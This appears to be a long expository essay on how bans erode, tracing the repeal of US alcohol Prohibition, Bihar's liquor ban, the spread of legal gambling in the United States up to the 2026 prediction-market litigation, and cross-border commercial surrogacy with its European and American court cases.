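García-Jimeno's draft compares county votes on alcohol from before Prohibition with votes from its last years or after repeal. Three-quarters of counties had dry majorities in the earlier votes, but only 35% did in the later ones. Opinion shifted most in places that were already fairly tolerant of alcohol, while support for Prohibition grew in many of the driest counties.

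John D. Rockefeller, a wealthy and committed supporter of the ban, was among those who changed their minds. He complained that "a vast army of lawbreakers has appeared" and that crime had reached a record level. He also thought drinking had generally increased, but the consumption estimates contradict this. Voters can turn against a ban because of beliefs about it that are partly wrong.

A rival explanation is that the Depression made governments desperate for the tax revenue that legal alcohol could provide. García-Jimeno tested this by comparing the budgets of more than 120 cities with their votes. Cities in financial trouble in 1928 or 1931 were no more likely than others to vote against Prohibition, nor were cities whose finances worsened between those years.

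The test rules out only a local version of the explanation. The federal government had also taxed alcohol before Prohibition, and a voter in a solvent city could still have wanted alcohol taxes to replace some of the income tax. All the cities shared one federal budget, so a comparison between them cannot detect that motive.

The Depression cannot have started the loss of support for Prohibition. New York, Montana, Nevada and Wisconsin all repealed their enforcement laws before the stock market crashed in October 1929, and the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment began its advertising campaign in 1928. But the Depression may well have decided when repeal came. It helped the Democrats win the 1932 election, and they were much more united on repeal than the Republicans. In the House of Representatives, Democrats voted for repeal by 179 to 32 and Republicans by 109 to 89.

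Congress sent the Twenty-first Amendment to specially elected state conventions, whose candidates ran openly as "wet" or "dry". The conventions completed ratification in December 1933.

In his draft, García-Jimeno also simulates what would have happened if voters had known the true cost of enforcement from the start. The typical city cuts enforcement to almost half the level in his main model, and he suggests that Prohibition might then have lasted longer. People have fewer reasons to campaign against a ban that the authorities seldom enforce. But such a ban also prevents less drinking, so lasting longer would not have made Prohibition more effective.

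### Local control after repeal

Repeal ended the national ban but did not make alcohol legal everywhere. The Twenty-first Amendment let each state set its own policy, and *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) attributes the resulting mix of state laws to the political concessions that repeal required. Alabama, Kansas, Mississippi, North Carolina, North Dakota and Oklahoma stayed dry at first, though four of the six allowed beer. Kansas had adopted its ban in 1880, before national Prohibition, and kept it after repeal.

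Some of the other states took over alcohol distribution, while others licensed and regulated private sellers. About half of all states let counties or towns decide whether to allow sales. Arnold and Sieg cite earlier research showing that states were more likely to allow this local choice if their residents disagreed strongly about alcohol and a large minority was on the losing side.

Texas was the largest of these states. Between 1937 and 1952 its counties held at least 302 referendums on alcohol, and the vast majority offered a choice between staying dry and allowing only beer and wine. Texans could therefore relax the ban county by county and legalise weaker drinks before stronger ones.

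Local choice has a weakness, because people in a dry county can drive to a wet one. Arnold and Sieg found that such spillovers between counties were small in Texas in the 1930s and 1940s, although they note that road safety became a bigger concern later. They estimate that the best single statewide policy would have raised voters' welfare by 43% compared with Prohibition, and the best set of local policies by up to 79%. These figures come from a model of how people voted, and they measure how well the rules matched voters' preferences. They do not directly count illness or crime.

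### Bihar's ban since 2016

The Indian state of Bihar has had a stricter ban than the Volstead Act since April 2016, forbidding people to drink alcohol as well as to make or sell it. In August 2026 the National Council of Applied Economic Research published a critical assessment of the ban. According to The Pioneer's *JD(U) rules out review of Bihar's liquor prohibition law amid Manjhi's remarks* (2026), the council found that lifting the ban could increase the state's revenue by 14 to 15%. It also concluded that the ban had led to more bootlegging and greater use of other intoxicants.

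Neither the revenue estimate nor the growth of bootlegging shows whether people in Bihar drink less than they would without the ban. The JD(U), the party whose leader introduced the ban, says it has greatly improved the lives of rural women. That would be an important benefit, but the party is not an independent judge of its own law.

Several politicians complain about enforcement without opposing the ban. Prokerala's *Jitan Ram Manjhi again calls for a Gujarat-style liquor ban in Bihar* (2026) reports that Manjhi, a minister in the national government, considers the law sound in principle but alleges that poor people are more likely to be punished while the influential escape. Bhai Birendra, of the rival RJD party, says that liquor sales have risen and that some police officers have grown rich from them, but he still supports prohibition and wants stronger enforcement.

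The government has responded by tightening the rules. In June 2026 the minister for prohibition announced new raids, scanners to detect liquor in transit and criminal cases against owners of companies whose products the police seize (Prokerala, *Liquor company owners to face fines if consignments seized*, 2026). In September the chief minister, Samrat Choudhary, confirmed that the ban would continue (Webindia123, *Nitish Kumar made a historic decision, liquor prohibition will continue in Bihar*, 2026).

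Bihar has visible evasion, complaints of corruption and a large loss of revenue, yet its ban remains in force. This is evidence that such problems do not always lead to repeal, and that the need for tax revenue is not enough to cause it. One difference from the United States may be who controls enforcement. New York could stop helping to enforce a national law that its voters disliked, but Bihar's government is responsible for both the ban and the police who apply it, so no city can formally withdraw, even though officers can still take bribes.

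Even so, pressure for exceptions has begun. Prokerala's *Bihar* (2026) reports that Pappu Yadav, an independent member of India's parliament, has suggested strict rules around schools and temples but different ones for five-star hotels. This change would keep most of the ban in place but give wealthier drinkers a legal supply.

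## Gambling and the spread of lawful exceptions

The exemption suggested for Bihar's five-star hotels would be small, but American gambling law shows how far small exceptions can spread. By the end of the 19th century, most of the United States banned gambling. States began to loosen their bans in the 1920s and 1930s, usually one kind of gambling at a time, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018).

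New Jersey banned all gambling by constitutional amendment in 1897. The state later allowed betting on horse races during the Depression to raise revenue, bingo run by churches and other nonprofit groups in 1953, and a state lottery in 1970. Voters rejected statewide casinos in 1974 but approved them for Atlantic City alone in 1976. Each exception covered one product, place or type of seller, and the rest of the ban stayed in force.

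### From numbers games to state lotteries

Long before states sold lottery tickets, people in many American cities played an illegal lottery called the numbers. A bettor chose three digits and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. A win commonly paid 500 or 600 times the stake, so the organisers kept 40 to 50 cents of each dollar and used this money to pay their street sellers and often the police. In 1972 the Knapp Commission, an inquiry into police corruption in New York City, found that plainclothes officers assigned to gambling collected regular payments from the people they were supposed to arrest.

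New Hampshire sold the first tickets in a modern state lottery in 1964. The state had neither a general sales tax nor an income tax on wages, and legislators wanted money for schools. New York followed in 1967. New Jersey was third, and ten more states started lotteries within the next five years. By 2020, 45 states had one.

In 1975 New Jersey added a daily three-digit game that closely copied the illegal numbers game. The police now had to arrest people for selling almost the same bet that the state sold in shops. Congress had long banned lottery advertisements from the mail, but that year it exempted printed advertisements for lawful state-run lotteries.

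### How one exception leads to another

A legal form of gambling can weaken the ban on other forms because it produces revenue, gives rise to an industry and leads people to compare it with the forms that are still illegal.

Atlantic City shows how lost revenue can lead states to legalise gambling. When its casinos opened, Nevada was the only other state with casinos, and about 60 million people could drive to the city on one tank of petrol. Then casinos opened on tribal land, and nearby states legalised their own. Residents of a state without casinos could gamble and pay tax across the border, so its ban cost it revenue without stopping them. By 2011 Atlantic City was losing so much business that New Jersey voters agreed to let the legislature legalise sports betting.

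Allowing one kind of gambling can strengthen the legal case for allowing others, as well as the political one. In *California v. Cabazon Band of Mission Indians* (1987), California tried to apply its limits on bingo and card games to tribal land. The Supreme Court ruled against it, partly because California ran a lottery and allowed several other kinds of betting. The Court reasoned that the state regulated gambling rather than prohibiting it, and that its power to regulate did not extend to the reservations. Congress responded in 1988 with the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act, which lets tribes negotiate for casino games in any state that permits such games for any purpose. Connecticut let charities hold occasional casino nights, and because of that exception the Mashantucket Pequot tribe won the right to negotiate for a full casino. Its casino, Foxwoods, opened its gaming tables in 1992 and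 became one of the largest in the world.

Licensed gambling companies can also become some of the strongest defenders of what remains of a ban, because they want their own exception to grow but want the law to keep competitors out. According to the trade publication Gaming Intelligence, the head of the American Gaming Association (AGA), which represents licensed casinos, took credit for helping to push "sweepstakes casinos", websites that present casino-style games as promotional prize draws, out of many important markets. The AGA, which has an obvious interest in a high estimate, also says that illegal operators cost the states more than $15 billion a year in tax, according to SoloAzar, another trade publication.

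The sequence from lotteries to casinos to sports betting doesn't prove that each exception caused the next. Growing public tolerance of gambling could have produced all three, although it would not explain Foxwoods. Exceptions can also stop spreading. Georgia and Texas have run lotteries since the early 1990s, yet at the end of 2025 neither had legal commercial casinos or sports betting. Californians, who already had a lottery and tribal casinos, rejected two sports betting measures in 2022.

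### The 2006 payments law and online poker

By the early 2000s Americans could play poker for money on websites run from abroad, where state police could do little about them. Congress responded in October 2006 with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act. The Act made it a crime for a gambling business to accept most kinds of payment for unlawful online bets, and it required federal regulators to make banks and card networks block those payments. It did not make playing an offence, and it left other federal and state laws to define which bets were unlawful.

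PartyGaming, which owned the largest online poker site, was listed on the London Stock Exchange. Its shares lost more than half their value on the first trading day after Congress passed the bill, and the company stopped taking American players' money once the president signed it. The Act therefore shifted much of the business to PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, privately owned rivals that stayed and accepted more legal risk.

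Those rivals kept their American customers until April 2011. That month, federal prosecutors charged 11 people connected with the three leading sites, including the founders, with bank fraud, money laundering and other offences. The sites soon closed to American players. Prosecutors later alleged that Full Tilt owed players around the world about $390 million and had only about $60 million in the bank. Pressure on intermediaries reduced supply, but it took more than four years and a criminal case to remove the companies that stayed.

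A legal market appeared soon afterwards. In December 2011 the Justice Department published an opinion that the Wire Act, a 1961 federal law against betting by telephone and other wires, applied only to sports betting. Legal online poker sites opened in Nevada, Delaware and New Jersey in 2013.

The 2006 Act also exempted fantasy sports, in which players assemble imaginary teams and score points from real athletes' performances. FanDuel and DraftKings built large businesses on these contests, so they already had millions of customers when sports betting became legal. They became the two largest American sportsbooks (companies that take bets on sports).

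### What the Supreme Court decided in Murphy

Congress had tried to stop exceptions to gambling bans from spreading to sport. In the early 1990s Nevada was the only state with legal sports betting in casinos, but other states were considering it. The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992 forbade states to authorise or license betting on sport. Four states could keep the sports betting they already had, and New Jersey had one year to legalise it in Atlantic City but did not do so.

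The Act let the attorney general and sports organisations sue any state that tried to legalise sports betting, but it did not make sports betting a federal crime. Congress's budget office expected the Act to cost the federal government nothing, because state police would enforce the states' own bans.

New Jersey legalised sports betting in 2012. The leagues sued and won. In 2014 the state tried again by repealing its ban only for bettors aged 21 or over at racetracks and Atlantic City casinos. The leagues sued again, arguing that a selective repeal amounted to an authorisation.

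The Supreme Court agreed that a repeal counted as an authorisation, but this did not help the leagues. Under the Constitution, Congress can regulate people and companies but can't give orders to state legislatures, a rule called the anticommandeering principle. The leagues argued that the 1992 Act only prohibited state action and did not require any. The Court called this distinction "empty", because an order to keep an old law controls a legislature just as much as an order to pass a new one. It also explained that the principle stops Congress from shifting the cost of its policies onto the states. The 1992 Act had been so cheap for Congress because it shifted costs in this way.

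The Court then struck down the rest of the Act. Otherwise, states could have licensed private casinos to take sports bets but could not have run sports lotteries themselves. Most people in 1992 considered lotteries much less dangerous than casinos, so the Court thought this result would have seemed "exactly backwards" to the Congress that passed the Act.

The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Murphy* did not depend on public demand, and it would also have defeated a federal order to keep a ban that everybody supported. Congress could still have banned sports betting directly and paid to enforce the ban, but it did not. Each state's own ban also stayed in place until that state changed it. Demand mattered before the case, when it gave New Jersey a reason to keep fighting, and afterwards, when legislators and voters decided whether to legalise.

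By December 2025, when Missouri took its first legal bets, 39 states and the District of Columbia had legal sports betting. According to an American Gaming Association (AGA) press release reproduced in TechDash's *Commercial Gaming Revenue Hits $78.7 Billion in 2025*, customers bet $166.94 billion on sports that year. Sportsbooks kept $16.96 billion and paid $3.71 billion of it in tax. Legal Sports Report's *Sportsbooks Make More Money From Slower Betting Growth In 2025* gives a slightly lower revenue figure of $16.89 billion from the AGA's later annual report. This figure excludes sportsbooks run by tribes.

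The AGA's growth rates imply that bettors lost about $10.20 of every $100 they bet in 2025, up from about $9.20 in 2024. Sportsbooks can therefore earn more even when betting grows slowly.

### Prediction markets

The newest exception, prediction markets, comes from federal financial law and has reached states that never legalised sports betting. A prediction market is an exchange where people trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. If a contract on a team's victory costs 60 cents, the buyer gains 40 cents if the team wins and loses 60 cents if it doesn't. Customers trade with one another and the exchange charges fees, whereas a traditional sportsbook takes the other side of each bet. The customer's possible gains and losses are still much like those of a bet.

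Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets, is registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that has traditionally overseen markets such as oil and crop futures. It began offering sports contracts in January 2025. *Kalshi's fight over sports betting is hurtling towards the Supreme Court* (Roberts, 2026) reports that sport accounts for over 85% of bets on the exchange. A petition quoted by Front Office Sports (2026) says that Kalshi has advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states". In court, however, Kalshi argues that it is not a betting platform.

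Kalshi argues that Congress gave the CFTC exclusive authority over contracts on registered exchanges, so states cannot apply their gambling laws to them. *Murphy* does not rule this out. In that case, the Supreme Court said that federal law can override state law by giving private companies a right to do something, as long as it doesn't give orders to the states themselves. The dispute is over whether Congress gave exchanges such a right to offer sports bets. State officials say that it did not, and that these contracts are still bets, whatever a company calls them.

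Minnesota went furthest in 2026, when it passed the first state law banning prediction markets. The law would have made it a crime to create or operate one. The federal government sued in May (ABC News, *Federal government sues Minnesota over prediction market ban*, 2026), and a federal judge blocked the law on 27 July, five days before it was due to take effect. Levy (2026), in *Minnesota's first-in-the-nation law banning prediction markets is halted in federal court*, writes that the judge thought Kalshi, its rival Polymarket and the CFTC would probably win.

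Since then, most appeals courts have sided with the states.

| Date in 2026 | Court | State | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Third Circuit | New Jersey | For Kalshi, 2–1 |
| 27 July | Federal district court | Minnesota | Ban blocked while the case continues |
| 28 August | Ninth Circuit | Nevada | For the state on sports contracts |
| Early October | Sixth Circuit | Tennessee and Ohio | For the states |
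| 17 November | Fourth Circuit | Maryland | For the state, 2–1 |

In the New Jersey case, the Third Circuit held that sports contracts are "swaps", a type of financial contract that federal commodities law covers (ElHachem, 2026, *Federal Appeals Court*). The Ninth Circuit concluded that federal law probably does not displace Nevada's gambling rules for sports contracts, but it sent the question of election contracts back to the lower court (Meggesto, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Upholds State and Tribal Authority Over Sports-Related Event Contracts*). *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face State Gambling Laws* (ReadWrite, 2026) covers the Sixth Circuit's ruling. In the Maryland case, the two judges in the majority reached the same result for different reasons (Tupikova, 2026, *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland*). Kalshi told Reuters that this decision showed its opponents had no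 single coherent argument (Raymond, 2026, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*).

Most of these rulings concern temporary orders, so the judges were estimating who would eventually win, but the rulings still have immediate effects. Levy's *Federal appeals court panel gives Nevada a win in its fight* (2026) reports that Kalshi said its sports, entertainment and election contracts were blocked in Nevada. The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026), however, reports that the CFTC is pressing exchanges to ease their geographic restrictions.

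New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. Kalshi has until 7 December to respond, and by 5 December the Court had not decided whether to hear the case, according to the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Flaherty v. KalshiEX, LLC* (2026). Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia have filed a joint brief, and so have 145 tribes and tribal organisations. Kalshi's lawyer Paul Clement, who argues that federal law stops New Jersey from restricting sports betting, represented the sports leagues in *Murphy*, where he defended a federal law that stopped the state from allowing it. An industry executive predicted in Fortune (2026) that if the Court takes the case, it will probably rule in June 2027.

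If Kalshi wins, state bans on sports betting would remain law, but a close substitute could be sold everywhere. The states could close this exception if they win.

### Evidence of harm since 2018

States legalised sports betting at different times, so researchers can compare households in states that had already legalised it with similar households elsewhere. *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison using records of household transactions. It found that online betting spread quickly after legalisation, and that households put less into savings and investments rather than cutting other gambling or ordinary spending. Households already short of money fared worst, with more credit card debt and more frequent overdrafts.

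*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) uses credit records and finds that average credit scores fell by about 0.3% in states that legalised sports betting, while bankruptcies and debts sent to collection agencies rose. The effect on people who bet heavily could be much larger than the average, because most people in the data probably did not bet.

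Both studies suggest that the old bans prevented a good deal of betting. If legalisation had only moved existing customers from illegal bookmakers to licensed ones, household finances should have changed little. The results leave out the enjoyment people get from betting and the costs of enforcement, so they do not settle whether the bans were worth keeping.

Evidence on gambling addiction is less consistent. Yeola, Allen, Desai and colleagues (2025) found in *Growing Health Concern Regarding Gambling Addiction in the Age of Sportsbooks* that American internet searches for help with gambling addiction were 23% higher than expected between *Murphy* and June 2024. More people may have had problems, but advertisements for helplines could also have prompted some of the searches. In surveys by the National Council on Problem Gambling, the share of adults who reported at least one sign of problem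 gambling "many times" in the past year rose from 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2021. It then fell to 8% in 2024, even though legal betting was still spreading.

### Tightening the rules again

Several states have already made their rules stricter. Ohio raised its tax on sportsbooks from 10% to 20% in 2023, six months after legal betting began. Illinois replaced its flat 15% tax with rates of 20% to 40% in 2024 and added a charge on every bet a year later. Ohio, Maryland, Vermont and Louisiana stopped sportsbooks from taking bets on the performance of individual college athletes. In Congress, supporters of the SAFE Bet Act proposed national limits on deposits and advertising in 2024, and they reintroduced the bill in 2025 after it did not pass.

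These measures mostly change the terms of legal betting and leave the industry in place. Higher taxes give a state a larger share of the revenue, so it would lose more from a new ban. States have been more willing to ban gambling businesses that pay them no gambling tax. California, for example, banned sweepstakes casinos starting in January 2026, with support from tribes that run licensed casinos.

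Governments have banned established forms of gambling, as Norway did with privately run slot machines in 2007. Lotteries were legal and common in the early United States and helped pay for roads and colleges. After a series of frauds, nearly every state had banned them by the Civil War. The Louisiana State Lottery Company, chartered in 1868, survived by selling most of its tickets by mail to people in other states. Congress banned lotteries from the mail in 1890, and the company lost its legal business in Louisiana within a few years. New Hampshire was the first state to run a lottery again.

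## Commercial surrogacy and buying abroad

A surrogacy ban can lose much of its force even if every clinic at home obeys it, because people can go abroad instead. Americans in states without casinos could similarly drive to states that had them, but people who want a child through surrogacy often travel much further, and they come home with a child whose legal parents the authorities have to identify.

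### Paid surrogacy as a repugnant transaction

In commercial surrogacy, the intended parents pay the surrogate a fee, while in altruistic surrogacy she receives at most her expenses and is often a friend or relative. *Ongoing Commercialization of Gestational Surrogacy due to Globalization of the Reproductive Market* (Hibino, 2022) reports that Britain adopted the altruistic model in 1985 and was the first country to regulate surrogacy.

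Whether the surrogate is genetically related to the child also matters. A traditional surrogate is the child's genetic mother, while a gestational surrogate carries an embryo made from other people's egg and sperm.

The economist Alvin Roth calls paid surrogacy a repugnant transaction, meaning an exchange that some people want to make and that others think the law should forbid, even though it does not obviously harm them. Reason's *Should You Be Allowed To Sell a Kidney?* quotes this definition from an interview about his 2026 book, *Moral Economics*. Repugnance in this sense differs from disgust because the objectors often cannot tell that the exchange has happened unless someone tells them. As with kidneys, they often object to the payment. Roth's 2007 paper gave adoption and egg donation for research as further examples.

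Opponents of surrogacy would reject the part of the definition about harm, since they believe the trade injures surrogates and children. In 2014 newspapers reported that an Australian couple had abandoned a baby boy with Down's syndrome, leaving him with his Thai surrogate while they took home his twin sister. An Australian judge found in 2016 that they had not abandoned him, but by then Thailand had changed its law. Roth distinguishes opposition based on harm from opposition on principle, and such evidence should sway only people who object because of harm.

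Stanford University's *What happens when markets collide with morality?* (2026) summarises Roth's explanation of why some bans fail. Contract killing is rare and drug dealing is common, although both carry severe penalties, because a drug deal, unlike a murder, involves only willing parties. In an interview with Thought Economics, Roth says that banning an exchange between willing parties will mostly produce a black market and many arrests. Surrogacy doesn't fit that prediction very well, because European bans have mainly sent clients to countries where the trade is legal.

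### Why the clients leave

A couple may buy surrogacy only once or twice in their lives, and it costs so much that travel adds relatively little to the total. If flights and hotels cost $10,000, they add 10% to the price of a $100,000 surrogacy. Nobody would spend $10,000 on travel just to drink a glass of whiskey legally, because the trip would cost far more than the drink.

An illegal surrogacy at home is also a poor substitute for a legal one abroad. It needs doctors who will risk their careers, and in France the woman who gives birth is the legal mother regardless of any agreement. A foreign clinic can work openly, and a foreign court can declare the clients to be the parents. India even put the clients' names on the first birth certificate while it allowed foreigners to hire surrogates there.

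A ban of this kind in effect raises the price of surrogacy to a level only some people can afford. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Europa*, a news agency report, puts the cost at $100,000 to $200,000 in the United States and $45,000 to $80,000 in Georgia and Armenia. Roth argues that surrogacy laws in France and Spain stop poor people, but not rich ones, from going to California.

People also go abroad from countries where altruistic surrogacy is legal. Hibino cites official British figures in which 162 children were born through surrogacy abroad and 136 in Britain. British clients who went abroad mentioned the difficulty of finding a surrogate at home and the lack of professional agencies to manage the process.

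### From India to Cambodia and beyond

India allowed commercial surrogacy from 2002, and its low prices attracted clients from abroad. Each later restriction moved part of the trade to a country with fewer rules.

| Country | Main restrictions | Where the trade grew next |
|---|---|---|
| India | Gay couples excluded in 2012, all foreigners in 2015 | Thailand and Nepal |
| Thailand | Foreigners excluded in 2015, after the scandals of 2014 | Cambodia |
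| Nepal | Ban in 2015 or 2016 | Cambodia |
| Cambodia | Ban in October 2016 | Laos and Myanmar, then Eastern Europe |

Hibino dates Nepal's ban to 2015, while Our Bodies Ourselves' *Chasing Global Surrogacy* gives 2016.

Clinics sometimes moved before the law changed. A laboratory offering surrogacy with a Thai partner clinic opened in Phnom Penh in September 2014, weeks after the Thai scandals broke and months before Thailand passed its law. Governments also learned to act faster. India took 13 years to exclude foreigners, while Cambodia banned the trade about two years after the laboratory opened.

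Hibino, who interviewed doctors, brokers and surrogates in India and Thailand, reports that some of the trade continued illegally across Asian borders. One broker in India planned to send surrogates abroad to escape the rules. This resembles the black market that Roth expects, but it formed among suppliers in poorer countries rather than in the clients' own countries.

India and Thailand both kept an exception for altruistic surrogacy among their own citizens. By January 2018 the Thai authorities had approved 140 cases, and about a third of the surrogates were not relatives of the intended parents. A Thai doctor told Hibino that local couples no longer had to go abroad. India's exception is narrower because its 2021 Act, in force since January 2022, requires the surrogate to be a close relative. The head of a large Indian clinic, who opposed the restrictions, said only 25 in every 1,000 of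 her cases had met that condition.

Clients from richer countries had to look elsewhere. Australians, who can use only altruistic surrogacy at home, have turned to the United States, Ukraine and Kenya, according to *Navigating Structural Tensions*, a study of Australian surrogacy agents. Radiocor reports an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 surrogacy births a year in Ukraine, about 90% of them for foreign couples. A surrogate there earns $15,000 to $20,000 plus a monthly allowance, while the average annual income is about $5,000.

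These figures show that many clients went to other countries, but not how many gave up. Each closure may have ended the plans of people who could afford surrogacy in India but not in California.

Estimates of the trade's value are much less reliable. *Moral frameworks of commercial surrogacy within the US, India and Russia* reports that India's industry made more than $400 million a year in profits, but other writers give that number as its total revenue. The consultancy Global Market Insights valued the worldwide trade at $14 billion in 2022. At $100,000 a birth, that would mean 140,000 births a year, at least 56 times the estimate for Ukraine, one of the main destinations. The consultancy may have counted other fertility services, but its figure is not a sound basis for judging how far bans have failed.

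### When the child is already born

After a child is born through surrogacy, a court can still refuse to enforce the contract. If it also refuses to recognise the intended parents, the child bears much of the penalty for what the adults did.

The European Court of Human Rights faced this problem in *Case of Mennesson v. France* (2014). Dominique and Sylvie Mennesson, a French couple, had twins through a gestational surrogate in California in 2000, using Dominique's sperm and a donor's eggs. A Californian court declared the couple the legal parents. The French authorities opened a criminal investigation, but a judge ended it in 2004 because the acts were not an offence where they took place. The family lived together in France while the dispute over the birth certificates went through the courts for years. In 2011 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, refused to register the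 certificates, reasoning that this would give effect to a void contract.

The European judges found no violation of the family's right to family life, because the four could live together much as other families did. But they held that France had violated the twins' right to private life, which includes a legal identity. Without recognised parents, the twins faced uncertainty over French nationality and would inherit on worse terms. The judges accepted that France might want to deter its citizens from going abroad, but ruled that it could not do so by denying children a legal tie to their biological father.

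The judgment left France free to ban surrogacy. It surveyed 35 other European countries and found that only seven expressly allowed surrogacy and four more seemed to tolerate it, but 24 allowed, or appeared to allow, recognition of parents who had used it abroad.

France then gave way in stages. Its courts first accepted the biological father's name on the foreign birth certificate, and two years later allowed the intended mother to adopt. In April 2019 the European Court said in an advisory opinion that national law must offer some prompt way to recognise the intended mother (Margaria 2020, *Parenthood and Cross-Border Surrogacy*). On 4 October 2019 the Cour de cassation recognised Sylvie Mennesson as the mother of the twins, who were almost 19.

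French legislators tried to stop the process. After a broader ruling in December 2019, the Senate voted to ban full registration of such birth certificates (Conflict of Laws). Parliament later tightened the rule on foreign certificates, but families could still ask a court to enforce the foreign judgment behind the certificate. In November 2024 the Cour de cassation accepted a Canadian judgment in favour of a single woman with no genetic tie to her child (Codazzi, 2024, *French Supreme Court Rules Foreign Surrogacy Does not Violate Public Policy*).

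The court's full assembly confirmed this approach in July 2026, in the case of two men who had three children through surrogacy in Canada. Codazzi-Nodet (2026) explains in *French Supreme Court Confirms Surrogacy Foreign Judgments Are Not Per Se Contrary* that the judges weighed the ban against the child's right to private life and found no other French procedure quick and certain enough to protect the child. French courts must still check that the surrogate consented. Parliament could change the outcome by creating a separate procedure, since the ruling depends partly on the lack of one.

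European law doesn't always favour the returning family. In *Paradiso and Campanelli v. Italy*, a couple brought home from Russia a baby who turned out to have no genetic link to either of them. Italy took the child away for adoption. A panel of the European Court of Human Rights first found a violation, but the court's Grand Chamber upheld Italy's action in 2017. Valc (2025), in *Towards an international consensus on cross-border surrogacy*, criticises the judgment for presenting the state's interest in ending an illegal situation as the child's own interest.

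Hibino, by contrast, objects that international efforts to recognise these families encourage more people to buy surrogacy abroad. This is plausible, since recognition removes a large legal risk. People in France who want surrogacy must still go abroad, and many can't afford to, so Margaria goes too far in writing that going abroad has made domestic bans a "dead letter".

### The American reversal

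A similar dispute arose in the United States after Mary Beth Whitehead agreed in 1985 to bear a child for William and Elizabeth Stern, a New Jersey couple, for $10,000. Whitehead, a traditional surrogate, refused to give up her daughter after the birth. In the *Baby M* decision of 1988, the New Jersey Supreme Court declared the contract void and compared the payment to the sale of a child. It gave William Stern custody because it thought this was best for the girl, but it restored Whitehead's rights as her legal mother.

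Michigan made paid surrogacy a crime in the same year, and New York banned payment in 1992. All three states later relaxed their rules. New Jersey made gestational surrogacy agreements enforceable in 2018, after an earlier governor had vetoed two similar bills. New York legalised paid gestational surrogacy from February 2021. In April 2024 Michigan repealed the last state law that made paid surrogacy a crime, and the repeal took effect in 2025.

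Part of the explanation is medical. Gestational surrogacy was very new when Whitehead signed her contract, and it later became the usual method. It avoids one of the main objections to the older practice, which is that a birth mother is paid for her genetic child. Roth noted in 2007 that people widely condemned such payments, while a largely unregulated market had grown up in gestational surrogacy. New Jersey legalised only the gestational kind, so a contract like Whitehead's remains unenforceable there.

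Residents of these states could also travel to California, where the courts had upheld gestational surrogacy since 1993. The bans caused trouble even for families who had broken no law. Tammy and Jordan Myers, a Michigan couple, had to adopt their own genetic children after an unpaid surrogate gave birth to the twins in 2021, and they campaigned for the new law.

Public support alone is not enough to end a ban on surrogacy. Roth says that surveys he conducted with colleagues found large majorities for legal surrogacy in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States, yet Germany and Spain still ban it. Access to surrogacy abroad may help explain why, since the people with the most money and the strongest wish for a child can hire a surrogate in another country and so have less reason to campaign for legalization at home.

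### Bans that follow citizens abroad

Some governments have extended their surrogacy bans to cover citizens who go abroad. Italy had punished surrogacy within its borders since 2004. In October 2024 its Senate approved a law that allows Italians to be prosecuted for using surrogacy in other countries, as Fortune's *Italy outlaws surrogacy for citizens abroad* (2024) reported. Università Cattolica's *Surrogacy as a universal crime* lists the penalties as three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million. The law took effect on 3 December 2024 and applies even where surrogacy is legal.

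Others want surrogacy banned in the destination countries themselves. In 2025 Reem Alsalem, the United Nations special rapporteur on violence against women and girls, urged states to abolish surrogacy in all its forms, including unpaid surrogacy. She recommended an international treaty and penalties for clients, clinics and agencies, but not for surrogates. Special rapporteurs are independent experts whose recommendations do not bind governments. Slovakia wrote a ban into its constitution the same year, and by June 2026 Italy and Chile were promoting an international moratorium, according to Famiglia Cristiana's *La moratoria internazionale sulla maternità surrogata*.

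Agreement on surrogacy still looks distant. In October 2026 the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced on Instagram that he was going to have a child through surrogacy. In a hostile article in the Italian magazine Tempi, *Il premier gay Jetten e l'orrore patinato dell'utero in affitto in Olanda*, Grotti (2026) complained that the media had applauded him.

Enforcing a ban on conduct abroad requires evidence from abroad. Many countries will help a foreign prosecutor only if the act is also a crime under their own law. Associazione Luca Coscioni's *Petition to European Parliament* (2025) argues that this rule makes Italian prosecutions very difficult, if not impossible, when the surrogacy took place where it is legal. The association campaigns against the law, but the obstacle is real. Italian prosecutors can still use evidence found in Italy, such as bank records, messages or the parents'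 own statements.

A ruling reported on 4 December 2026 in NT+ Diritto's *Non può essere negato il differimento di pena alla madre sospettata* shows how hard it can be to prove surrogacy abroad. A convicted woman asked to postpone her sentence because she had a child under three. Lower judges refused because they believed a surrogate in Ukraine had given birth to the child. The woman had a Ukrainian birth certificate but no medical records of a pregnancy, and the police had no record of her crossing the border. Italy's highest criminal court overturned the refusal and held that unproven surrogacy could not cancel a mother's rights.

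Italian courts have also continued to protect children born through surrogacy abroad. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, a court in Pesaro let a second father adopt such a child despite the new law. JURIST's *Italy dispatch* (2026) describes a ruling that recognised three legal parents. None of these decisions convicted anyone under the 2024 law, but they are weak evidence about its future because the law can't punish earlier acts, and a pregnancy, an investigation and a trial together take years.

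For more than a decade, three Australian jurisdictions (New South Wales, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory) have banned their residents from paying for surrogacy abroad. Judges have referred some couples to prosecutors, but no prosecution was publicly known by 2024. The laws may still have deterred some people, since even a small risk of prison matters to someone about to become a parent.

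Governments can enforce some bans on conduct abroad. American and Australian courts have convicted citizens who sexually abused children in other countries. Those cases have a victim, and the abuse is usually a crime where it happens, so the local police have reason to help. In a surrogacy case, the surrogate, the clinic and the foreign government may all regard the birth as lawful, and a conviction could take a parent away from the child.

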